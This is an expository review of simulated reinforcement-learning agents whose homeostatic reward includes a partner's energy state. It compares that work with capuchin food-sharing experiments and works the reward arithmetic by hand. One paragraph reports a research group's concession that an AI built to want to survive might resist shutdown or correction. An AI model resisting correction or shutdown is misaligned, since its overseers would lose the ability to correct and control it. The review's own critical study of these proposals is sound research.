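# Helping among simulated agents whose reward includes a partner's homeostatic state

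## Homeostatic reward and the proposal to link two agents' needs

Homeostasis is the regulation of internal body states, such as temperature or blood sugar, within a range compatible with life. Since 2024 a few researchers have built simulated agents that regulate an internal state, nearly always a store of energy. They pair the agents so that one, the Possessor, has access to food and the other, the Partner, depends on the Possessor for it. In these simulations, the Possessor learns to feed the Partner if its own reward drops when the Partner's energy drifts out of range, but not if it only receives information about the Partner's energy. Here, "helping" means passing food to a partner in need or rescuing it, and does not imply that the agents feel anything.

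Some of the researchers take this as a clue to how caring behaviour arises in animals and how to build machines that look after people. How good a clue it is depends on how much the experimenters specified by hand, most of which is in the reward.

### Reward computed from an internal state

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent receives an observation, chooses an action and gets back a number, the reward. A learning algorithm adjusts the agent's policy, which is its rule for turning observations into actions, to increase the sum of future rewards. The algorithm multiplies a reward t steps away by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is less than 1, so later rewards count for less. The agent can respond only to what it observes, and training strengthens the responses that increase reward. An agent can observe a quantity at every step even if its reward does not depend on that quantity.

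The designer of a simulated agent usually chooses its reward, such as points for winning a game. An animal has no such designer, and in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, Keramati and Gutkin (2014) asked how a brain might construct reward from the condition of the body, developing a theory they had first published in 2011. In their view, feedback models of homeostasis could explain why a deficit triggers a correction ("go eat"), but not how an animal turns that correction into a long plan in an uncertain world. Reinforcement learning could explain the planning, but took the reward as given.

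Their construction starts from the homeostatic state, a list of regulated variables H = (h₁, …, h_N) that might include glucose level and body temperature. Each variable has a setpoint, its ideal value h*ᵢ. The drive D measures how far the whole state lies from the setpoints:

D(H) = ( Σᵢ |h*ᵢ − hᵢ|ⁿ )^(1/m)

The free parameters m and n control how steeply the drive rises as the deviation grows. An outcome that shifts the state by an amount K has the reward D(H) − D(H + K), the amount by which it lowers the drive. The value of food therefore depends on the state of the body that receives it.

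The simulations of helping use the same idea in a step-by-step form. In Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, the reward is

r = β(D_t − D_{t+1})

where β is a positive scaling constant. One of their environments has a single variable, energy e, with its setpoint at 0 and drive equal to e². A meal adds 0.1. Suppose a hungry agent at −0.5 eats and rises to −0.4. (The arithmetic here leaves out the small amount of energy that the agent burns at each step.) Its drive falls from 0.25 to 0.16, so the reward is 0.09β. Now give the identical meal to an agent at +0.5. Its energy rises to 0.6, its drive rises from 0.25 to 0.36, and the reward is −0.11β. Overeating costs this agent slightly more than the same meal earned the hungry one, because the squared curve gets steeper with distance from zero. The break-even point lies at −0.05, where the meal carries the agent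 just past the setpoint to +0.05 and leaves the drive unchanged.

The squaring also makes a meal worth more when the need is greater, which matters once there are two agents. At −0.9 the same meal is worth 0.17β, nearly double its value at −0.5.

Rewarding the *fall* in drive, and not low drive itself, looks like an odd choice at first. An agent could let itself go hungry and then collect a large reward for recovering. Keramati and Gutkin proved that discounting removes this loophole: for any γ below 1, the policy that maximises discounted reward is also the policy that minimises discounted deviation from the setpoint. Their proof works in continuous time. In discrete steps, leaving β aside, the result comes from regrouping the terms of the sum:

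Σ_{t≥0} γ^t (D_t − D_{t+1}) = D₀ − (1 − γ) Σ_{t≥1} γ^(t−1) D_t

The agent cannot control the starting drive D₀, so it can raise the left side only by keeping the later drives low. If γ is exactly 1, the second term vanishes. The total over any finite period is then the first drive minus the last, so an agent that nearly starved in between scores the same as one that stayed comfortable throughout. Keramati and Gutkin compare this to a walker who must get from a drop-off point to a pick-up point while spending as little time as possible at height. If early height counts for more, the best route goes straight down and stays in the valley. If the walker counts only ascents against descents, with no discounting, every route scores the same.

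The same regrouping shows how death affects such an agent's total reward. If death ends the simulation and training counts no reward afterward, the total is the same as if the agent had stayed at its final drive forever. Dying hungry is therefore as bad as staying equally hungry forever. The end of the simulation carries no penalty of its own, so an agent that dies with a drive of zero loses nothing, which seems strange for a model of survival.

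Because the agent learns from discounted sums of reward, it can also act before any deficit appears. Keramati and Gutkin tested their model against an experiment in which animals were given a distinctive cue before daily injections of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. The temperature drop was large on the first day and had faded by the eighth. On the ninth day the cue came without the ethanol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal, evidence that they had learned to warm up in advance. A simulated agent with drive-reduction reward learned the same anticipatory response, whereas a pure feedback rule would respond only after the temperature dropped.

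### Adding the partner's drive

Everything so far concerns one body. To connect two, Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, added a term to the drive:

D = D_self + w · D_partner

This is called homeostatic coupling. The coupling weight, w, sets how much a unit of the partner's drive counts relative to a unit of the agent's own. Yoshida and Man used w = 0.5. The agent still earns reward by reducing D, but it can now do so by lowering either its own drive or its partner's.

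Under the squared drive, an agent with energy at −0.1 has one meal, which it can eat or pass to a partner at −0.5. Eating the meal brings the agent to its setpoint and lowers D by 0.01. Passing it lowers the partner's drive by 0.09, which at w = 0.5 lowers D by 0.045, more than four times as much as eating does. At w = 0, passing would not lower D, so the agent would do better to eat. If both agents are at −0.5 and w is 0.5, eating is better because it lowers D by 0.09, compared with 0.045 for passing. With the partner at −0.5, the agent gains more by eating if its own energy is below −0.275 and more by passing if it is above. In this comparison, an agent coupled at w = 0.5 gives food to a needier partner unless its own need is also serious. The comparison covers only single steps, whereas a trained policy also depends on what comes later.

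"Coupling" may suggest that the partner's hunger drains the agent's own energy. It does not. The agent's energy stays where it was, and only the number that training tries to reduce goes up. Yoshida and Man themselves describe the coupling in their 2024 paper as a term in the individual's reward function. (How close this comes to simply giving two agents a shared reward is a matter of some algebra, which belongs with the explanation of the results.)

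An experimenter can switch the coupling on or off and separately choose whether the agent receives the partner's state as an input. Yoshida and Man first compared the four resulting conditions in the 2024 food-sharing test.

| Condition | Name in the papers | Does the agent observe the partner's state? | Does that state enter the agent's drive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | No | No |
| Observation-only | cognitive empathy | Yes | No |
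| Coupling-only | affective empathy | No | Yes |
| Full | full empathy | Yes | Yes |

In the coupling-only row, the agent's reward depends on its partner's energy level, although the agent cannot observe that level. The simulator uses both agents' energy levels to compute the reward during training, but gives the policy only the agent's own level as input. The agent can therefore learn that giving food away tends to increase its reward, but it cannot learn to give when its partner is in need unless something else it observes happens to reveal that need.

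*Brain-Inspired Affective Empathy Computational Model and Its Application on Altruistic Rescue Task* summarises the usual distinction in psychology. Cognitive empathy is the ability to imagine and infer what another is feeling, while affective empathy means being directly affected by another's emotional state through matching it. In the second column, these terms describe only how the agents are built. "Cognitive empathy" means that the policy network has one more input. In the basic experiments this is the partner's true energy, supplied by the simulator, so the agent infers nothing. "Affective empathy" means that the drive has one more term. Nobody measured a feeling in either case, so this report uses the plainer names in the first column from here on.

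### Vulnerable machines and shared distress

The idea of coupling two agents' needs came from an older argument about what machines lack. Man and Damasio made that argument in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019. They observed that researchers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals without specifying whose goals. A living thing has its own goals because it has to keep itself alive, and through feelings it senses how well it is doing. Man and Damasio proposed giving machines a body that can be harmed and a process resembling homeostasis, so that they would have a reason to prevent harm. A robot can guard against threats only if it has some grasp of its own internal state, as Science News explained in *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*. Man and Damasio looked to soft robotics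 and deep learning to make such robots feasible.

They predicted that such machines would show equivalents of feeling, work better across a range of environments, and give researchers a platform for studying consciousness and intelligence. None of these predictions concerns how the machine would treat others. A robot that protects its own body has a motive to stay intact, but concern for others requires a further step.

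Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues, including Man and Damasio, addressed that step in *Preventing antisocial robots* (*Science Robotics*, 2023). They argued that work on artificial empathy had concentrated on recognising emotions and performing suitable responses but had neglected affect, and that a machine that reads distress accurately without being moved by it resembles a sociopath. They proposed an AI that is both artificially vulnerable and fully empathic. Damasio told Crable in *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?* (University of Southern California) that such an AI must plan and behave "as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself". The coupled drive expresses this requirement almost literally in arithmetic, with w representing how far the agent treats harm and benefit to its partner as its own.

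Neither paper tested food sharing. The 2019 article is a Perspective, the journal's label for an argued proposal, and the 2023 article is also an argument for a design. So the claim that reading another's need is insufficient without a stake in it was still a hypothesis when the experimenters took it up. Man is an author of both proposals and of the 2024 and 2025 simulations. This doesn't discredit the results, but the simulations are a first test by people close to the idea and should not count as independent confirmation of it.

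The proposal combines vulnerability with a link to others, and the four conditions vary only the link. Yoshida and Man define vulnerability as a feedback loop in which a worsening internal state makes it harder for the agent to repair that state. By this definition, two of their three environments contain little vulnerability short of death, since a hungry agent there can do everything a well-fed one can. Low energy stops an agent from moving only in the third. If coupling produces helping in all three, then helping may not need much vulnerability.

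*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the argument, defines vulnerability and mortality more strictly. An agent is vulnerable to the extent that changes to its sensors, actuators or policy make it more likely to enter a terminal state, which no action can leave. An agent is mortal if it faces such states and no outside reset will rescue it. The agents in Yoshida and Man's simulations do not meet this definition of mortality, because the simulations restart after every death.

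In the 2025 paper, Christov-Moore and colleagues also propose an explanation of where care comes from. They argue that an agent that wants to survive for a long time in an uncertain world should try to keep its options open, and that other capable agents can widen those options. Protecting those agents then becomes useful, and the agent may come to treat them as part of itself. As direct support, they cite the finding that helping appeared only when the partner's deviation entered the agent's own drive. The finding fits the last part of the argument, in which an agent that already treats the partner as part of itself takes care of it. It gives little support to the earlier part, because the experimenters wrote the partner's drive into the reward and chose its weight, so the agents did not come to include the partner through any need of their own.

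The same authors concede that a machine built to want to survive might resist being shut down or corrected. But they argue that a powerful agent with no stake in the world could be even more dangerous, and that a vulnerable one may accept correction more readily because it shares some of our priorities. This is a guess about agents far more capable than those in these simulations, where a Possessor can only eat, fetch food or give it away.

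## The food-sharing test of November 2024

Yoshida and Man based their first test on experiments with monkeys. They released it in November 2024 in a paper for a workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and called their findings preliminary. The test uses the smallest simulated world in which the four conditions can differ, which is simple enough that one can work out on paper what a well-trained agent should do.

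### Capuchins at a mesh partition

Brown capuchins are among the very few primates that regularly share food outside the bond between parent and offspring. In *Preliminary data on voluntary food sharing in brown capuchin monkeys* (1993), the primatologist Frans de Waal and his colleagues Luttrell and Canfield put two capuchins in adjacent cages separated by wire mesh and gave food to only one. The other monkey got some of the food in all 18 tests, and in 10 of them the monkey with the food pushed some through the mesh. De Waal and Berger (2000) pointed out in *Payment for labour in monkeys* that the monkey with the food could have kept all of it by staying away from the mesh.

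Yoshida and Man based their drawing of the set-up on the version in de Waal (1997), *Food transfers through mesh in brown capuchins*, in which one monkey received cucumber for 20 minutes and then the other received apple for 20 minutes. Among females, the more the first let the second take, the more the second let the first take when the roles changed. The monkeys need not have kept track of favours to do this, because two females who like and tolerate each other will sit together at the mesh, and food will pass both ways. To test that explanation, de Waal (2000), in *Attitudinal reciprocity in food sharing among brown capuchin monkeys*, ran the experiment six times with each of 16 female pairs. Within a pair, the second female shared more in the tests where the first had shared more than usual. A stable friendship would not produce that variation between tests, so he suggested that each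 monkey mirrors the attitude the other shows at the time.

Most of this sharing consisted of one monkey letting the other take food. In the 9,896 food interactions of the 1997 study, active giving made up 0.3% of transfers. Usually the two monkeys sat side by side while the one without food reached through the mesh for pieces that the other held or had dropped. De Waal named this "facilitated taking". The possessor ate most of the food, and the partner mostly got leftovers. Possessors also seemed to guard their supply, leaving fewer whole pieces by the mesh when a partner was there than when the other side was empty. When both monkeys had food, a partner holding cabbage collected apple from the possessor at 13.6 times the rate of a partner holding grapes.

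Yoshida and Man kept the two individuals, the food on one side and the barrier, but left out almost all of the monkeys' behaviour. The simulated Partner cannot reach, beg or move closer, and the roles never change, so the agents cannot learn reciprocity. The Possessor cannot eat and leave scraps, because each step offers one meal to one agent. Going without food is also much more serious in the simulation, which ends if the Partner gets nothing for long enough, whereas the capuchins had monkey chow at all times.

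The simulation covers only deliberate giving at some risk to the giver, which is the rarest kind of food transfer between capuchins at the mesh. It is therefore a poor model of how capuchins share, but it isolates the effect of coupling because the Partner cannot get food through tolerance or as a returned favour.

### One meal per step

Each agent's energy is either High or Low. The Possessor can EAT, which sets its own energy to High, or PASS, which sets the Partner's energy to High. (One sentence of the 2024 text describes PASS as raising the Possessor's energy, an error Yoshida and Man corrected in 2025.) A High agent that gets no food on a given step falls to Low with probability 0.1, and a Low agent stays Low until it gets food. Both agents start at random levels. An episode, meaning one run from start to reset, ends after 2,000 steps, or earlier if either agent spends ten consecutive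 steps at Low.

With only two levels, High and Low, there was no distance from a setpoint to square, so Yoshida and Man defined the drive as the negative natural logarithm of a level's desirability. They set desirability at 0.95 for High and 0.05 for Low, which makes the drive about 0.05 at High and 3.00 at Low, a difference of about 2.94. The coupling weight w was 0.5 in both coupled conditions, so raising the Partner from Low to High lowers the Possessor's total drive by half that difference, about 1.47.

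Yoshida and Man trained the Possessor with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. The policy was a small recurrent network with 16 hidden units and a memory that carries over from step to step. Its only inputs were the energy levels that the Possessor could observe in each condition. The discount factor was 0.99. Yoshida and Man trained the policy for 25,000 steps, compared with a million for the next task in the paper, and repeated the training 20 times per condition. They then counted the agents' actions over a test run of 1,000 steps.

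### Results in the four conditions

Episodes became long only in the two coupled conditions. The results appear in charts without printed values, and the text gives the direction of the differences but not their size.

Without coupling or observation, the Possessor rarely chose PASS, and episodes did not lengthen over training. Adding the Partner's energy level to the Possessor's inputs gave similar results. The reward in this observation-only condition still depended only on the Possessor's energy, and EAT is better for that energy than PASS in every state.

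In the coupling-only condition, the Possessor passed food often, and the Partner was seldom Low. Yoshida and Man interpreted this as a strategy of giving more than necessary because the Possessor could not tell when the Partner needed food. When the Partner was Low, the Possessor chose PASS more often in the full condition than in the coupling-only condition. Yoshida and Man took this as evidence that the Possessor had learned to pass food when the Partner needed it.

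Episode length is a crude measure of helping. The paper doesn't give the following estimates, but they follow from its transition probabilities. If the Possessor always eats, a Partner that starts High lasts about ten steps before it falls and another ten before the episode ends. Averaged over random starts, an episode lasts about 15 steps. But if the Possessor chose between EAT and PASS with equal probability, the episode would last more than 5,000 steps on average, far past the cap, because it would end only when one of the agents missed nine or ten meals in a row while Low. A long episode therefore shows that the Possessor passes food fairly regularly, but not that it does so at the right times.

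An untrained network with two actions usually chooses each about half the time. If these networks did too, the coupled agents did not have to discover passing food. Training would have removed the behavior from the uncoupled agents and left enough of it in the coupled ones to keep both parties alive.

The count of PASS actions while the Partner was Low has a different problem, which Yoshida and Man noticed themselves. The count was similar in every condition except the full one, but for different reasons. Uncoupled Possessors hardly ever passed food. Coupling-only Possessors passed it often, but their Partner was rarely Low, so few of their passes were counted. The share of steps with a Low Partner on which the Possessor passed food would have been more informative.

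### How much coupling is enough

There are only four combinations of energy levels, so the better action in each can be worked out by hand. Yoshida and Man made this argument for an uncoupled Possessor, which always does best to eat, but not for the coupled one. The calculation below uses only their numbers, but they did not make it themselves.

The drive before the action is the same whichever action the Possessor takes, so the better action is the one that leads to the lower expected drive. Total drive is lowest when both agents are High. A Low Possessor adds 2.94 to that minimum, and a Low Partner adds 2.94w.

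When the Possessor is High and the Partner is Low, eating the food guarantees that the Possessor stays High and the Partner stays Low, which gives a penalty of 2.94w. Passing the food guarantees that the Partner becomes High, but the Possessor falls to Low with probability 0.1, which gives an average penalty of 0.294. Passing is therefore better when 2.94w exceeds 0.294, which means w must be above 0.1.

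| Possessor | Partner | Expected excess after EAT, w = 0.5 | Expected excess after PASS, w = 0.5 | PASS is better if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | 1.47 | 0.29 | w > 0.1 |
| High | High | 0.15 | 0.29 | w > 1 |
| Low | Low | 1.47 | 2.94 | w > 1 |
| Low | High | 0.15 | 2.94 | w > 10 |

For any weight between 0.1 and 1, the Possessor does best to pass when it is High and the Partner is Low, and to eat in the other three cases. The values 0.95 and 0.05 don't affect this, because they set the size of the gap, which multiplies both sides of every comparison. The threshold of 0.1 comes from the chance that an unfed agent falls, so if that chance were 0.3, the threshold would be 0.3.

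Helping increases total reward at even lower weights when later steps are counted. A High Possessor that passes food to a Low Partner has a 0.1 probability of falling to Low, and it would stay there for only one step because it can eat on the next. The Partner stays at High for ten steps on average. With later steps discounted at 0.99, the threshold falls to about 0.011.

A weight of 0.5 is five times the one-step threshold and more than forty times the longer-run one. Yoshida and Man report no other positive weight for this test, in 2024 or in their 2025 version. They compare a setting where helping never improves the agent's reward with one where it improves it greatly, so their results don't show how trained agents behave near the threshold, where the two actions earn almost the same reward and learning is likely to be less reliable. A sweep of weights between 0.1 and 1 might have shown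 little change in the full condition, since the best action is the same throughout that range.

The figure of 0.1 does not apply to other food-sharing tasks. In *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, Sanyal (2026) found that agents switched from eating to passing at a weight of about 0.91 in a one-step task with different rules.

This arithmetic also limits what the full condition could reveal. When w is 0.5 and the policy receives both energy levels, selective helping is the best available policy, so the open question is whether PPO finds it. The charts suggest that it largely did, in a short training run and with no reward for the act of passing. Yoshida and Man conclude that a minimal requirement for prosocial behaviour is "an internalized motivation for the well-being of others". In this environment, that conclusion nearly restates the reward, because a Possessor whose reward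 ignores the Partner gains nothing from a PASS. The Partner cannot repay the Possessor or affect its energy in any other way.

### Indiscriminate and selective feeding

The coupling-only Possessor faces a harder problem than the one in the table, because it does not receive the Partner's level. It has to act on the odds. Suppose that the Possessor is High and that the Partner is Low with probability q. If the Possessor eats, the chance of a Low Partner at the next step is q plus a tenth of the remainder, or 0.1 + 0.9q. If it passes, that chance is zero, but the Possessor itself risks falling with probability 0.1. At w = 0.5, looking one step ahead, passing is better when

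0.5 × (0.1 + 0.9q) > 0.1

which means when q is above 1/9, or about 11%. A Partner that has just received food has a 10% chance of being Low after one step without another meal, and a 19% chance after two. Two steps without a pass are therefore enough to make the next pass worthwhile, even though the Partner is probably still High. Indiscriminate feeding of this kind is a sensible response to missing information when the Partner's hunger is costly and passing is cheap.

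After the opening steps, a Low Possessor can infer that the Partner is High. Eating always leaves the Possessor High, so it can be Low only if it passed on the previous step, and in that case the Partner is High. But a Low Possessor should eat anyway, and the Possessor's own level does not help it find out when the Partner has become Low, which is the information it lacks.

A simple policy for such an agent is to alternate PASS and EAT. The recurrent network could in principle learn to do this, but the paper does not show that it did. The table below compares this policy with the best one for an agent that observes the Partner, which is to pass only when the Possessor is High and the Partner is Low. Both columns show long-run averages calculated from the transition probabilities at w = 0.5, not the behaviour of the trained networks.

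| | Alternate PASS and EAT | Pass only when High and the Partner is Low |
|---|---|---|
| Steps on which the Possessor passes | 50% | 9% |
| Time the Partner is Low | 5% | 9% |
| Time the Possessor is Low | 5% | 1% |
| Average excess drive | 0.22 | 0.16 |

The Partner is better off with the Possessor that cannot observe it. That Possessor gives it food every other step regardless of its state, so the Partner often gets a meal just before it would have needed one. The selective Possessor gives food only once the Partner is Low, which leaves the Partner Low for one step each time. But the selective Possessor gives away far fewer meals and is almost never Low itself. Because its own drive counts twice as much as the Partner's at this weight, the weighted total of the two drives is lower than with the alternating Possessor.

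In this environment, observing the Partner's need mainly benefits the giver. This fits the charts, in which the coupling-only Partner was seldom Low, and it means the full condition is not clearly the more caring one. Selective feeding is more efficient, but a Partner would do better with the indiscriminate Possessor. This result depends on the rule that surplus food does a High agent no harm. In the paper's later tasks, energy is continuous and an agent can overeat, so indiscriminate feeding also harms the Partner.

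Capuchins adjust their sharing in a similar way. Hattori, Leimgruber and colleagues (2012), in *Food-related tolerance in capuchin monkeys*, used the same kind of mesh chamber with 12 pairings of adult females. For ten minutes, the partner either ate apple or sat behind a panel that kept her from reaching it. The other monkey either could see this or had her view blocked by an opaque screen. This second monkey then received apple, and the experimenters counted how often she let her partner take some in the next ten minutes.

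A capuchin that had watched her partner eat allowed 2.25 transfers on average. The average was 5.08 when the partner had eaten out of sight and 6.08 when the partner had not eaten, whether or not the capuchin had been able to see this. The difference between 5.08 and 6.08 was not statistically significant. A capuchin that did not know whether her partner had eaten thus shared roughly as much as she did with a partner that had not, much as the coupling-only Possessor keeps passing food to a Partner that may not need it. A capuchin that had seen her partner eat shared less, as the full-condition Possessor does. The averages are rough because there were only 12 pairings, individuals differed widely, and two monkeys allowed no transfers.

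Hattori and colleagues offered two explanations. The monkey may grasp that a partner who has just eaten needs less, or the sight of another monkey eating may make her hungrier or more competitive. Monkeys that had watched their partner eat did not collect their own food any faster, and aggression was rare throughout. This is some evidence against the second explanation, but the experimenters could not rule it out. The second explanation cannot apply to the simulated Possessor, because watching the Partner get food has no effect on its own energy or on the weight it gives to its own hunger.

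## Why the agent that only observed need did not help

Yoshida and Man conclude that prosocial behaviour requires an internalised motivation for another's well-being. They base this mainly on the observation-only Possessor, which rarely passed any food. But one can predict that result from their analysis of the environment's rules, without training any agents.

### Eating is always best for an uncoupled Possessor

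Yoshida and Man drew a diagram of every possible transition between the four combinations of energy levels. Eating always leaves the Possessor High, whereas passing the food risks a fall to Low or keeps it there. Eating is therefore the best action for the Possessor's own energy in all four combinations. In their 2025 version, Yoshida and Man added that this holds whatever the probability of falling. (At a probability of exactly zero, a High Possessor would do equally well either way.)

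The Possessor's best action is always EAT, whatever the Partner's level. Observing that level therefore cannot increase the Possessor's reward, because an observation helps only when the best action depends on it. The none and observation-only conditions have the same best policy, and a perfectly trained network would ignore the extra input. Training could test only whether PPO finds that policy. If the observation-only Possessor had kept feeding its Partner, the most likely explanation would have been that it had not finished learning.

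However, the diagram leaves out the end of the episode. A Possessor that always eats lets the Partner starve, usually within about 20 steps, and the episode then ends for both. If the Possessor lost any reward because of that ending, it would have a selfish reason to feed the Partner, and knowing the Partner's level would help it choose when.

### The Partner's death costs an uncoupled Possessor nothing

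Suppose the episode ends at step T. The Possessor's return, meaning its discounted total reward, is

β Σ_{t=0}^{T−1} γ^t (D_t − D_{t+1})

Regrouping the terms as for an endless run, but stopping at step T, gives

β [ D₀ − (1 − γ) Σ_{t=1}^{T−1} γ^(t−1) D_t − γ^(T−1) D_T ]

If the episode never ended and the drive stayed at D_T from step T onward, those steps would contribute (1 − γ) D_T (γ^(T−1) + γ^T + …) to the subtracted part, which equals the last term in the brackets. Ending the episode therefore has the same effect as freezing the drive at its final value.

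An uncoupled Possessor that has been eating is High when the Partner dies, so its drive stays at 0.05, the lowest possible value. The weights on the drives after D₀ add up to 1 however long the episode lasts, so the return cannot exceed β(D₀ − 0.05). A Possessor that always eats gets exactly this return. This completes the argument from the diagram.

The agent did not help because drive-reduction reward depends on changes in drive. A fed agent that stays fed gets zero reward at each step, so it loses no reward if the episode ends early. Yoshida and Man measured performance by how long both agents stayed alive, but the uncoupled Possessor's reward did not depend on that.

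Yoshida and Man do not give this derivation. It follows from the reward in their papers, assuming that their code computes reward this way and treats death as terminal, so that the learning algorithm counts nothing after it. If the algorithm instead carried its estimate of future reward over into the next episode, with no reward for the reset itself, the Partner's death would benefit the Possessor, which would start the new episode Low half the time and earn reward by eating to return to High. The Possessor would still have no reason to feed the Partner.

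Keramati and Gutkin did not have to deal with early death, because their proof considers only paths that end at the setpoint, where the final drive is zero. In the food-sharing test, the final drive, D_T, matters a lot once the agents are coupled. If the Partner starves, D_T includes w times the drive of a Low agent, and the Possessor's return is the same as if the Partner had stayed Low forever.

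With a different reward, the uncoupled Possessor could have a reason to help the Partner, or even to let it starve. The table applies when both agents start High, the Possessor keeps itself fed, and γ is 0.99.

| Reward at each step | Return if the Partner starves after about 20 steps | Return if the Possessor keeps the Partner alive | Better for the uncoupled Possessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive reduction, β(D_t − D_{t+1}) | 0 | Slightly below 0 | Never feed the Partner |
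| A bonus b for each step survived | About 18b | About 100b | Keep the Partner alive |
| A penalty equal to the current drive, −D | About −0.9 | Below −5 | Let the Partner starve |

The bonus could be very small. When a High Possessor passes food, its expected drive rises by 0.294, and it recovers this on the next step by eating. With γ at 0.99, passing the food lowers its total discounted reward by about 0.003β. A meal given just before the Partner would have died extends the episode by about 20 steps. If the experimenters added a bonus of 0.001β per step to the usual reward, those extra steps would add about 0.018β, six times the reward lost by passing the food.

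In theory, an observation-only Possessor with this bonus should feed its Partner, but only at the last possible moment, because the Partner's hunger does not reduce the Possessor's reward until it ends the episode. A Possessor that could not observe the Partner would have to pass food on a schedule and waste some of it. Observation would therefore improve the timing of help even though the reward contained no term for the Partner's welfare. Sanyal ruled out incentives of this kind in his 2026 experiments by letting the actor's episode continue after the partner died.

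### Coupling is a weighted shared reward

In the coupled conditions, the drive is D_self + w · D_partner. Substituting this into the reward gives

r = β[(D_self,t + w · D_partner,t) − (D_self,t+1 + w · D_partner,t+1)]

r = β(D_self,t − D_self,t+1) + w · β(D_partner,t − D_partner,t+1)

r = r_self + w · r_partner

At w = 0.5, the Possessor gets its own drive-reduction reward plus half the reward the Partner would get for the same step if the Partner were also a homeostatic learner.

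Researchers who train several agents together were using this kind of reward well before the food-sharing test. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, defined a prosocial agent as one that maximises (1 − α) times its own reward plus α times its partner's. Dividing the coupled reward by the positive constant 1 + w puts it in this form, with α = w/(1 + w), and does not change which policy is best. A coupling weight of 0.5 therefore corresponds to α = 1/3, and a weight of 1 to α = 0.5, where both agents count equally. Peysakhovich and Lerer mostly kept α at or below 0.5. In that range, an agent will accept a loss only if the two agents' combined reward goes up.

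Peysakhovich and Lerer showed that prosocial reward can serve a player's own interests. In a Stag Hunt, two players do best if both hunt the stag, but a player who hunts alone does badly, so learners often settle for foraging, which is safer. Making just one of the two players prosocial raises the chance that both end up hunting, which also raises that player's own payoff. The coupled Possessor gets no such benefit, because it never gains energy by feeding the Partner.

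*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) measured how much weight agents must give others' rewards for them to cooperate. The agents were first trained to pursue only their own reward, then made to exchange a growing share of it. In one game with seven agents, the group's total reward averaged 295 when each agent gave every other agent's reward a third of the weight it gave its own, and 540 when that fraction rose to two fifths. A similar test on the Possessor would have shown the weight at which a trained network starts to pass food.

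The weight can also vary. *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-Interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (Kong, Huang and colleagues, 2024) has agents give part of their reward to others as gifts and adjust the amount to how friendly each recipient seems, which protects a generous agent from exploitation. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) adds preferences for altruism and fairness, taken from psychology and behavioural economics. Homeostatic coupling differs from these methods mainly in that the shared quantity comes from a regulated internal state instead of points in a game.

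The equivalence holds because Yoshida and Man add the two drives together. Keramati and Gutkin's general formula allows for a root over the whole sum, which would make the two agents' needs interact. Suppose the drive were √(e_self² + 0.5 · e_partner²), where e is energy measured from the setpoint, and the Possessor gave a meal that raised the Partner from −0.5 to −0.4. The drive would fall by 0.071 if the Possessor were at its setpoint but by only 0.024 if it were at −0.9. With the drives simply squared and added, the fall is 0.045 in both cases. With the root, the Possessor would get less reward for the same help when it was hungry itself, and no fixed weighting of two separate rewards would reproduce that. Sanyal also argues that coupling can be more than a relabelled social reward, based on an agent whose internal regulation takes in the partner's distress before the agent plans.

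### Information without a motive

A sceptic can say that Yoshida and Man built helping into the objective, so it is no surprise that the agents learned to help. On this view, the experiment confirms that PPO can solve a small problem but reveals little about where prosocial behaviour comes from.

The observation-only and full Possessors had the same network, inputs and actions, and differed only in their reward. Both had accurate information about the Partner's need, but only the full Possessor used it to help. It had to learn for itself which action would relieve the Partner and when to take it. The comparison shows that an agent can know about a need without having a reason to meet it, and that here the reason came from the reward that learning increases. Anyone who hopes that a machine will become helpful once it recognises distress well enough has to explain where its reason to help will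 come from.

The reply is correct, but it justifies the experiment only as a demonstration. In reinforcement learning, an input changes the reward only if the designer makes the reward depend on it, and in this environment the Possessor could not gain from helping in any other way. Anyone who had worked through the rules would have expected this outcome, so it adds little support to the hypothesis that prompted the experiment.

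This result adds even less to what we know about animals. Seeing another animal in need may itself disturb the observer's own state, in which case observing need and being affected by it would normally occur together. The simulation cannot test this, because the experimenters decided in each condition whether the Partner's need would affect the other agent's reward.

Calling the motive "a minimal requirement" also implies that it is necessary, which is a stronger claim than that it was enough in this task. Yoshida and Man describe prosocial behaviour by its effects, as food sharing that extends the well-being of both agents. An agent that shared food for entirely selfish reasons would fit that description, and the survival bonus shows how easy it would be to build one. Even their narrower claim, that agents motivated by self-regulation need an added coupling mechanism, holds only if the partner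 can do nothing for the agent's own regulation.

### A need for company

A partner could matter to an agent's own regulation by providing company. Keramati and Gutkin said their theory covers only rewards that have a regulatory system behind them, and they left social rewards as a challenge for later work. Khan (2025), in *[Social] Allostasis*, gives simulated animals such a system for social rewards. Allostasis means staying stable by adjusting setpoints to the conditions, whereas strict homeostasis keeps them fixed.

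Khan put six agents in a small world with limited food. Each agent regulates its Energy, with a setpoint of 0.7, and its Socialness, with a setpoint of 0.8, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Eating raises Energy, and touching another agent raises Socialness. The agents do not learn. At each step, a fixed rule selects the stronger need based on the two deficits and the food and company the agent can see.

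Two signals modelled on hormones adjust this regulation. A cortisol-like signal rises when an agent's needs are unmet and food or company is scarce. In some agents it lowers the Energy setpoint, so they seek less food. An oxytocin-like signal rises in both agents after one grooms the other. In the agents that respond to it, a high level makes them harder to stress and less sensitive to differences in rank.

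Khan compared three kinds of agent: homeostatic agents with fixed setpoints, allostatic agents that respond to the cortisol-like signal, and social allostatic agents that respond to both. He ran each kind 24 times, for 30,000 steps, in each of three worlds, where food was constant, changed gradually or changed abruptly. The social allostatic agents lived about 29% longer on average than the homeostatic ones and about 19% longer than the allostatic ones. Their advantage was greater where food was less predictable.

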